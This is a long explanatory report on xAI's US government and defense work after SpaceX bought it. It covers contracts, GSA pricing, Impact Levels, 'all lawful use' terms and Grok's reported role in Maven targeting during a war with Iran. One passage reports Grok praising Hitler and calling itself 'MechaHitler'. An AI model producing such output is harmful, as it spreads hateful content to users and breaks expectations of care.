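# xAI's US Government and Defense Work Inside SpaceX

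## How xAI became part of a defense contractor

xAI is an American artificial intelligence developer that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models that most people meet as a chatbot on the social network X. Since July 2025 xAI has also sold Grok to US public bodies under the name Grok for Government. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI outright. The US military can therefore now get an advanced AI model, most of its large satellite launches and part of its satellite communications from one supplier.

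xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023 and had reached Grok-4.3 by April 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. SpaceX puts the number of people using Grok's AI features at about 117 million a month by the end of March 2026. It presents the link with X as a key advantage over rivals, since the model can draw on roughly 350 million posts a day. ("Truth-seeking", a phrase that recurs throughout the filing, is the company's own description of Grok.) The government version also has a second name, "xAI Gov", which appears in the glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

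Grok entered the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) through the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon created the office in 2022 by merging several smaller data and AI units, and its job is to get data and AI tools into use across the armed services. In July 2025, the CDAO gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

The department goes by two names. Congress named it the Department of Defense in 1949, and in September 2025 President Trump signed an order letting it also call itself the Department of War. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) uses "Defense Department" in its own text but quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, using "Department of War".

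### SpaceX's defense business before the merger

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and became known for landing and reusing rocket boosters. By its own count, it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the 2025 National Security Space Launch program, through which the Space Force buys launches for military and intelligence satellites. US agencies, including NASA, supplied one-fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of roughly $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That total includes $3.2 billion from xAI and X, which SpaceX did not yet own in 2025. Assuming that nearly all the government money went to rockets and satellites, it made up about 24% of SpaceX's other revenue.

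Much of the upcoming launch work comes from an award made on April 4, 2025. The Space Force divided about 54 missions through 2029 among three companies, and SpaceX won 28 of them for $5.9 billion, according to Roulette and Taylor's Reuters report, *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) lists the exact "anticipated" value as $5,923,580,297. This is an estimate of what the government will spend, because it orders the launches in batches.

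That estimate is rough. The first batch of orders gave SpaceX seven missions for $845.8 million, at least three of them for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, according to Space Systems Command (2025). GovConWire, a trade publication, reported another five missions for $714 million. The twelve missions total about $1.56 billion, or $130 million each on average, well below the $212 million that the headline figure implies.

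SpaceX is the cheapest of the three launch companies, at an average of $212 million a mission. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, received 19 missions at an average of $282 million, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin received seven at $341 million. Missions differ in difficulty, so these averages are only a rough guide. Still, *This Is How U.S. National Security Has Become Dependent On SpaceX* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) reasonably concludes that the Pentagon could replace SpaceX's launches only at a much higher price.

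SpaceX also builds satellites for the NRO, but this work is classified and the public record is thinner. Press reports in 2024, not an award notice, put the contract at $1.8 billion. Trevithick and Rogoway connect the project with an effort to track moving vehicles on the ground by radar from orbit. An opponent who knows when a traditional spy satellite will pass over can hide things in time. With hundreds of small satellites, one could be overhead almost all the time. If the reports are right, SpaceX had moved from launching the government's intelligence satellites to building them.

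SpaceX sells satellite services to military and intelligence customers under the name Starshield, which it defines as a secure network for government customers and national security uses. It built Starshield using the engineering behind Starlink, its civilian broadband network, which had approximately 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Starlink carries data, and Starshield satellites can also collect it. Washington Technology lists target tracking, optical and radio reconnaissance, and early warning of missiles among their functions.

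Government users buy both Starlink and Starshield. The federal disaster agency uses ordinary Starlink after hurricanes, and the armed forces have put Starlink and Starshield equipment on warships and aircraft. One Army program head said at a 2024 conference that Starshield terminals were everywhere at exercises. The Starshield business has grown quickly since. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Starshield had gained more than $6 billion in multiyear US contracts, mostly through two Space Force awards. That is more than the anticipated value of the whole 2025 launch award.

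### The merger of February 2026

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Quartz, and most xAI shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each share they held. Fortune (2026) reported a value of $1.25 trillion for the combined company. Musk led both companies, so no independent buyer set the price, though outside investors had valued xAI at $230 billion in an earlier funding round.

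Musk's stated reason for the merger was energy. He argued that meeting AI data centers' large electricity and cooling needs on the ground would impose "hardship on communities and the environment", as quoted in GovConWire's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Advance Space-Based Artificial Intelligence*. Satellites in the right orbit get nearly continuous sunlight. Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, and that launching a million tons of satellites a year would add about 100 gigawatts of computing capacity annually. SpaceX has since told investors that it expects to begin deploying these satellites in 2028 at the earliest, about when Musk had expected them to already be the cheapest option. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) quotes Musk describing the combined company as a "vertically-integrated innovation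 engine" that joins AI, rockets, satellite internet and a social network.

Defense plays little part in these reasons. Four months later, though, SpaceX told investors that it expects its "existing government relationships and track record as large government contractors" to help it sell AI as governments buy more of it. SpaceX has an interest in persuading investors of this, but the statement is the clearest link it has drawn between its older business and AI.

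Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), published within days, is less flattering. It describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's own accounts also show that the merger, whatever Musk's motives, joined a business short of money to a profitable one. In 2025 the AI business, including X, lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion, while the segment that includes Starlink earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

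Along with Grok, SpaceX acquired the social network X, which xAI had absorbed in March 2025, and two groups of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. It also took on the Pentagon contract and considerable legal trouble. In January 2026, 35 state attorneys general had urged xAI to do more to stop Grok from generating sexual images of people without their consent, and British and French authorities were investigating.

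In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in its data centers. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than Starlink. At its full rate, the Anthropic agreement would supply about half of that revenue, so the AI segment's growth is a poor measure of how well Grok sells to the government or anyone else.

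### Who controls the company

Musk holds a large majority of the shareholder votes at SpaceX. The company has two main classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the company sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX projected that the offering would reduce this to 82.4%, or to 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX also planned to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, with new Class A shares, which may have changed the percentage slightly.

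Musk is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him from the board or the top jobs. Musk controls those shares, so he cannot be dismissed without his own vote, as Fortune (2026) noted. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent. Musk therefore has final say over the rockets, Starshield and Grok, subject to the law and the terms of the company's government contracts.

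### What Impact Levels mean

News reports about Grok in the military often mention "IL5", "IL6" or "IL7". These are Impact Levels, the Pentagon's grades for how sensitive the data in a cloud system is allowed to be.

IL5 covers the more sensitive kinds of unclassified information, including data from unclassified national security systems. A schedule for delivering spare parts to a military base would be an example. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret, such as a Secret plan for a military operation. People use IL7 for anything above that, such as Top Secret spy satellite images.

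The DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the security guide that cloud companies must follow, has levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, but no Level 7. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", for data above Secret, but officials removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The Pentagon still used the term IL7 in its May 2026 announcement, and Breaking Defense calls it "semi-official". A claim that a model is cleared for IL7 therefore cannot be checked against a published standard the way a claim about IL5 or IL6 can.

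Authorization at any of these levels permits a cloud service to process and store data of that grade, but a military office must still decide to use the service, pay for it, connect it and put data into it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's network operator, examines the service and decides what data it may hold. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that the IL6 review starts from the strictest civilian federal standard and adds military controls and a further set for classified data. Authorization can also carry conditions. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* says that its IL5 approval applies only if customers also use certain security and support products.

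In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had approved AI from eight companies, including SpaceX, for its IL6 and IL7 networks. It did not say when the models would be available there, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts. The announcement therefore does not show that the models were in use. Showing that would require other evidence, such as a statement by the unit concerned or a record of work done with the model.

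### Main dates

- **July 2025:** xAI launches Grok for Government, and the CDAO awards it a contract worth up to $200 million.
- **September 2025:** The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, agrees to offer Grok to agencies through March 2027, as GovConWire reported.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon agrees to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI.
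- **February 2, 2026:** SpaceX's acquisition of xAI takes effect.
- **May 1, 2026:** The Pentagon names SpaceX among eight companies approved to supply AI for its classified networks.
- **June 11, 2026:** SpaceX sets the price of its first public share sale at $135 a share, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).
- **August 2026:** The Pentagon lists the supplier of Grok for Government as "Starshield AI".
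- **October 20, 2026:** SpaceX reports that its AI revenue has overtaken Starlink's.

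## Grok for Government and the $200 million contract

On July 14, 2025, xAI announced a range of products for public bodies, a listing through which federal agencies could buy them, and a contract with the Pentagon. Some headlines conflated the three, such as Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’*. Only the contract came with government money, and probably much less at the start than the headlines suggested.

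### The product line

xAI (2025) headed its announcement "xAI For Government", while its post on X used "Grok for Government", the name that stuck. The company hoped to sell to federal, state and local governments and to national security agencies. It offered them:

- Grok 4, its newest model at the time, with its Deep Search feature and the ability to use other software as tools
- custom models for national security and scientific work, for selected customers
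- engineers with US government clearances, who would help customers put the models to work
- custom applications for fields such as healthcare, basic science and national security
- versions of its models for classified and other restricted networks, "soon"

xAI already sold the first item commercially. It described most of the rest as things it would be making available. The cleared engineers may matter most to a military customer, because a company cannot easily set up or repair a model on a classified network if its staff may not see what is there.

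### Selling to federal agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) keeps a catalog called the Multiple Award Schedule, which lets any federal agency buy on pre-negotiated terms. xAI's products were added to the catalog through Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to governments.

In August 2025, FedScoop reported in *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that Carahsoft's page no longer showed a federal offering from xAI, only one for state and local governments. That same month, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule. Wired, citing people who knew of the discussions, reported that xAI had been about to get a similar deal until Grok began posting antisemitic remarks in July. GSA responded that nobody should read a model's absence as a final decision, and that it was treating all companies equally.

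An xAI service agreement that FedScoop found on Carahsoft's website fits Wired's account. The file contains the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25", which puts the approval almost two weeks before the posts. GSA then changed course, most likely because of the posts, though Musk and President Trump had also fallen out in public in June.

Grok was back about two weeks later. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* describes emails Wired obtained in which Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told staff: "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Within days, agencies could buy Grok 3 and Grok 4 on GSA's online marketplace.

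On September 25, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have Grok 4 and a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, for $0.42 per organization until March 2027. The price works out to 28 cents a year, and xAI would also supply engineers and training. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

At 42 cents per agency, xAI would collect negligible revenue, only $42 if a hundred agencies signed up. Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* gives the list price as $360 per annual license and says each agency gets unlimited seats. If a license covers one person, an agency with 10,000 users would normally owe $3.6 million a year.

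The 42-cent offer brings xAI federal users. Staff who build their routines around Grok will be harder to switch to another product when the offer expires on March 14, 2027, and their agencies have to decide whether to pay more than a nominal price. The agreement also includes what GSA calls an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and alignment with federal security standards. An agency that wants to do serious or sensitive work with Grok therefore has a reason to upgrade before the offer ends. FedScoop's sources thought GSA had designed such deals partly to push agencies into authorizing the products faster, which would remove one of the main obstacles to later sales.

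OpenAI's experience suggests that the approach can work. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. In September 2026, GSA announced a new arrangement under which agencies get a discount but pay based on usage. The same could happen with Grok, but an agency that can try several competing models for about a dollar each can fairly easily drop the ones it does not like.

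### What the $200 million means

The $200 million figure for xAI's Pentagon contract is a ceiling, the most the government may spend, and gives little indication of how much it will spend. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the four AI contracts would total $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option in them, "which isn't guaranteed". Task & Purpose, by contrast, reported that the Pentagon was going to spend almost $1 billion.

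OpenAI's contract shows how large the gap between a contract's ceiling and the money committed can be. It came a month before the others, with the same $200 million ceiling. But the Pentagon "obligated", or legally committed, just under $2 million at the time of the award, as Breaking Defense (2025) noted. That is 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, but had raised its recorded potential value by only one dollar, to $1,999,999.

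That record may be incomplete, because OpenAI had agreed in February to supply classified networks, and payments for such work need not appear in a public database. Still, the record fits poorly with the idea that $200 million was paid out in 2025.

No comparable record has surfaced for xAI. In September 2025, DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that the department had posted no public contracting records for the four deals. The Pentagon may have initially committed about $2 million to xAI, but this is a guess based on OpenAI's similar contract.

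Even the full $200 million ceiling is small compared with SpaceX's older business. It is slightly less than the estimated average of $212 million per launch in SpaceX's 28-mission award, and a commitment of $2 million would cover about 1% of a launch.

### What the contracts require

More than 400 pages of contract papers became available after The Intercept sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported that all four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to build prototype AI tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The CDAO had said in July 2025 that it particularly wanted "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions.

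All four agreements provide for information sharing as well as software. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. The Pentagon may brief the companies on military operations, threats and its own plans. It may also give them benchmark datasets, which are collections of test tasks for military uses. These could be very valuable to a developer because they show what the Pentagon wants a model to do and how it will measure success.

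Engineers and policy specialists from each company also take part in tabletop exercises, which are discussions of a simulated crisis or operation. All four contracts contain language about refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". As worded, "autonomous systems" could mean anything from software that sorts files unattended to armed drones. When Task & Purpose asked in 2025 whether the awards covered live weapons or classified information, a defense official listed broad areas, including "warfighting" and "business", but did not answer the question.

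The companies must also run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what could go wrong with their next models. According to the contracts, this is because AI developers see new capabilities coming before anyone else does, so their warnings can spare the Pentagon a "strategic surprise". That is a sensible reason to ask them, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Pentagon could collect the companies' forecasts and have someone else check them. xAI's record supports such checks, since the company signed its contract within days of apologizing for chatbot behavior it had evidently failed to prevent.

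Some of the details in The Intercept's account concern other companies. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to place engineers with military units, including combatant commands. The Intercept does not report any duty in the 2025 documents that applied only to xAI.

It does report that OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", with the text blacked out, and that none of the released papers for xAI or Google has such a section. This is weak evidence that xAI's work gets less oversight, because the OpenAI section belongs to an agreement for classified networks and The Intercept was still waiting for xAI's equivalent agreement.

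As the project went on, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list but censored their descriptions as military secrets or confidential business information. The public can therefore learn less about what xAI later agreed to build than about the general terms of the 2025 agreements.

It is also uncertain whether every released page is genuine contract text. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts a dispute over one document, which asked for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation, and days later said it was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The dispute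 concerns OpenAI's documents, but xAI's came out of the same process. Terms that appear in all four sets are therefore safer to rely on than a clause that appears in only one document.

### Did the Pentagon favor xAI?

The award first drew suspicion because of its timing. On July 22, 2025, David Ingram and Ben Goggin of NBC News reported that xAI had joined the program late. Their main named source was Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for AI at the CDAO. According to the summary in The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, the program began under the Biden administration, and Parham said the office had not talked to xAI or X before he left in March 2025. A former Pentagon contracting official said that the xAI award "came out of nowhere".

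Parham was well placed to know whom the office was talking to, and there is no obvious reason to doubt his account of the period he saw, but he left about four months before the award. xAI may have been added during those months because its models had improved, because the office decided to include more companies, or because somebody powerful asked. Parham's account fits all three explanations equally well, so it supports the claim that xAI was added late but doesn't settle whether it was favored.

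The timing of the award also looked bad because the Pentagon announced it a week after a July 7 update to Grok. After that update, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code, but Task & Purpose reported that Grok still seemed to be using the name on the afternoon of the announcement. If Wired's sources are right, GSA had seen the same posts and backed away. The Pentagon went ahead, which suggests that it either had already settled the matter or did not consider the posts disqualifying. Its decision is some evidence of how it vets suppliers, but little evidence of favoritism unless it would have dropped another company for the same thing.

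Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised both complaints in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on September 10, 2025. Her office's release, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), lists her questions, including whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI was supposed to do, and who would be responsible for any failures caused by Grok. She also warned that nothing indicated any limit on Musk's use of government data, which could give xAI an advantage over competitors and make it hard to replace. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), an article her office reposted, she also asked how xAI's terms differed from those of the other three companies.

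Warren is a longtime critic of Musk, and she had not written to the Pentagon about the other three awards. Her letter relies on press reports for the claim that xAI was added late, so it does not independently confirm it. Her questions were still good ones. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon about them, a spokesperson said only that the department replies to members of Congress directly. Documents that The Intercept obtained a year later partly answer one of the questions by showing that all four companies had the same core terms.

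The Pentagon can also point to the $200 million ceiling that CDAO (2025) set for each of the four companies. The timing of the announcements does not single xAI out either. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that OpenAI got its contract in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI got theirs in July. The equal ceilings answer any charge that xAI got more money than the others, but not the actual charge that it should not have been on the list at all. If xAI was the weakest of the four candidates, giving it the same ceiling would have favored it.

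The CDAO said it chose these companies because it wanted to buy commercial AI instead of building its own, and to work with leading American developers. A defense official told Task & Purpose that such companies build the most advanced models and also "pioneer efforts" to deal with the risks. xAI had just released Grok 4 and had a fair claim to the first description, but a weaker claim to the second. DefenseScoop, citing The Verge, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently added safeguards because their models might soon help someone make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any such protections.

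Musk's relations with Trump make the simplest charge of favoritism less plausible. In June, during a quarrel with Musk over a spending bill, Trump had threatened to cancel all of the government contracts held by Musk's companies (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). But Musk still had friends close to the administration. Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had gone to work for xAI and was promoting Grok for Government on the day of the announcement.

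The clearest evidence of political help is that Gruenbaum said in an email that the instruction to put Grok back on GSA's schedule came from the White House. Nothing so direct has emerged about the Pentagon contract. The instruction can also be read as giving Grok only what its competitors had, since GSA had listed xAI's products before and xAI's three main rivals were already on the schedule. It also came six weeks after the Pentagon award and went to a different agency. Settling what happened at the Pentagon would require the CDAO's selection records from March to July 2025, showing who proposed xAI, when, and how its models scored against the others.

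## Grok on classified networks and in military operations

The July 2025 contract covered prototypes. The Pentagon and xAI needed a further agreement before Grok could work with Secret and Top Secret data. The Pentagon's main condition was that the supplier accept "all lawful use", meaning the military may use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits set by the company. xAI accepted in February 2026. Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only such model on the military's classified systems, refused.

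### What "all lawful use" permits

AI companies normally restrict how customers use their models. Anthropic insisted that its Pentagon contract continue to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person's approval.

In both cases the law permits more than Anthropic would. The Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, as Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on July 6. If the department may lawfully buy people's location records, it may well be lawful to have Grok search them for patterns. A supplier's ban on mass surveillance could rule out such searches, but terms allowing "all lawful use" would not.

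Warren pointed out that no law stops the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive requiring that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite that directive on its own, but it would need the supplier's consent to change a limit in a contract.

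The Pentagon's case is that the military, rather than its suppliers, should decide how it uses AI. Officials told Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, that the military cannot argue with a company over individual uses before or after each operation. Voters and courts have some control over the armed forces but none over a software company's executives. A supplier with a veto could also withdraw a tool that troops already depend on.

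A good answer from Anthropic's side is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the companies do not fully understand how their models will react in some situations, or why. A model might, for example, let a weapon shoot down a swarm of drones almost instantly, but with a tiny chance of firing on a civilian flight. The developer may know better than the customer how large that chance is, and has reason to refuse the use if it is too large.

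It is less clear that a supplier can enforce its limits on a classified network. Axios's sources disagreed about how much of the Pentagon's work Anthropic could see. The Intercept reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Government lawyers and inspectors could still apply a written limit, but the supplier would largely have to trust them to do so.

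Companies' agreements with the Pentagon may differ. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that xAI's agreement has similar limits.

After Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products out of national security systems. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that these actions were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a separate case over that designation was still before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in September. That court had not suspended the designation, so the Pentagon considered it still in force.

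### From signature to approval

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX's site in South Texas, Hegseth promised to put leading AI models on every classified and unclassified Pentagon network. He said Grok would go live inside the department that month, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Grok did not reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for commercial AI, until the end of August. That delay is a good reason to treat later announcements as plans until there is evidence that people were using the model.

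The evidence for the February agreement is fairly good, though neither side has published the text. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, an Axios report, cites confirmation from a defense official, and a source had already named xAI as the company willing to accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace it. In late February, there was no public sign of a working system.

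xAI's acceptance also strengthened the Pentagon's hand. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating, and officials insisted that both would have to accept the same standard. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, and approved their AI for its IL6 and IL7 networks, which hold classified data. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, if anything. It is also unclear what the May agreement added for xAI, which already had an agreement with the Pentagon. Warren asked Hegseth in July how the terms of the two agreements differed.

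### The claim of 2,000 targets

Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), described Grok's use in combat in a sworn statement dated June 15, 2026. According to Asia Times, he wrote that the military relies on versions of xAI's commercial products called the "Grok Gov Model". The model works inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software. The US Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes his claim that during the war with Iran, Grok, through Maven, "enabled" the military to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours.

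Over 96 hours, the rate averages one target every 2.9 minutes, or about 21 an hour. This figure covers the whole force, so it does not show how long an officer had to check each target. Many teams presumably worked at once. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about two hours and 24 minutes per target. Planners may also have chosen and reviewed some of the targets long before the war. However, the rate is not evidence that the review was careful.

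The statement is also vague about what Grok did. The model could have "enabled" the strikes by proposing targets, summarizing intelligence on targets that people had already chosen, or drafting the paperwork. An error in proposing targets could kill the wrong people, while an error in the paperwork might only cause delay. The passages the Justice Department quotes include no estimate of how many targets the military could have struck without Grok or how often the intelligence behind a strike was correct.

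Accounts of the statement differ on what Stanley credited. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* says he credited Maven as a whole, while the Justice Department and Asia Times attribute the result to Grok working within it. The difference may be small, because Stanley also praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". But Maven is a larger system, so its total does not measure Grok's share.

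According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The war had begun in late February, days after news of the xAI agreement. Michael has since said that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model" before it brought in others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

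If Stanley meant the first four days of the war, Grok would have had to go from a signed agreement to a working part of the targeting system in about a week. That is possible if engineers had prepared in advance, but officials had said Claude would be difficult to replace. The 96 hours may instead have come later in the war. Grok and Claude may also both have contributed, in which case nobody outside the government can tell what each one did.

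The statement is still good evidence that Grok was running in Maven by mid-June, because Stanley was in a position to know and lying under oath is a crime. Measured AI reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that, according to the same declaration, Grok was processing about two billion tokens, or fragments of words, a day on the Top Secret network. That suggests heavy use, although such counts usually include all the text a model is given as well as the text it produces.

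Michael's remarks in September also suggest that Grok was available in Maven. He said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier, and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He was defending a switch he had helped bring about, and Grok's speed does not show that its answers were better. But he would have had little reason to compare the models' speed in Maven if Grok was not available there.

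### The lawsuit behind the statement

Stanley's statement came out because of a dispute over air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its nearby data centers. The complaint concerns 27 turbines, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, and alleges that xAI runs them without permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires. Mississippi's regulator had decided that the turbines did not need those permits. The NAACP asked the court for penalties and an order shutting down the turbines until xAI obtained the permits.

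The Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It submitted Stanley's statement to show that cutting the power would endanger national security, along with a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that xAI sought dismissal the same day. Stanley was therefore writing to show how much the military needed Grok and had no reason to dwell on its mistakes or Claude's contribution.

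The motion also did not require anyone to test his account. Government lawyers argued that they had an absolute right to end the suit and that the judge had no role in reviewing their reasons. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claimed power to end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She then denied the company's own request to dismiss the suit, Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. She has not yet decided whether running the turbines broke the law.

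xAI has continued to cite military use in its legal defense. It told a federal appeals court that the armed forces rely on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

The military would not necessarily need all of these turbines even if Grok is as useful as Stanley suggests. He argued that a shortage of power or spare computing capacity would stop the Pentagon from deploying and upgrading the model. But Measured AI puts the whole Colossus cluster at roughly 770,000 AI chips, of which Anthropic has contracted for about 325,000 and Google for about 110,000, or 56% of the total. One of the three data centers, with more than 220,000 chips, also gets reliable power from the grid.

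SpaceX could presumably put the military's work ahead of its tenants' work, but moving classified work between buildings would take time, and the company might have to break or renegotiate profitable contracts. A shutdown would therefore threaten SpaceX's rental income at least as directly as it would threaten the Pentagon's access to Grok.

The Pentagon also has substitutes for Grok. Stanley called Grok "one of just three" proprietary models suitable for critical work on both Secret and Top Secret networks. Losing it would be a setback, especially if it has the unique features he attributed to it but did not name in the quoted passages. By September, however, Maven's users also had ChatGPT.

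### Grok on GenAI.mil

Most military staff did not get Grok until August 31, when the Pentagon added it and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini had been there since December. The US Department of War's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil* names the supplier as Starshield AI. The portal's version of Grok is cleared for IL5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* quotes the promise of "immediate productivity gains".

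The 3 million figure in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, is the number of people who may use the new models, not the number who do. In May, before Grok joined the portal, the Pentagon reported more than 1.3 million AI users among its staff. Some staff probably had access to Grok earlier by another route, since Axios described it in February as already available on unclassified systems.

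GenAI.mil also has fewer features than the products the same companies sell to the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil users could not build AI agents, connect other software or use the models inside an email inbox. Another official was more enthusiastic and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

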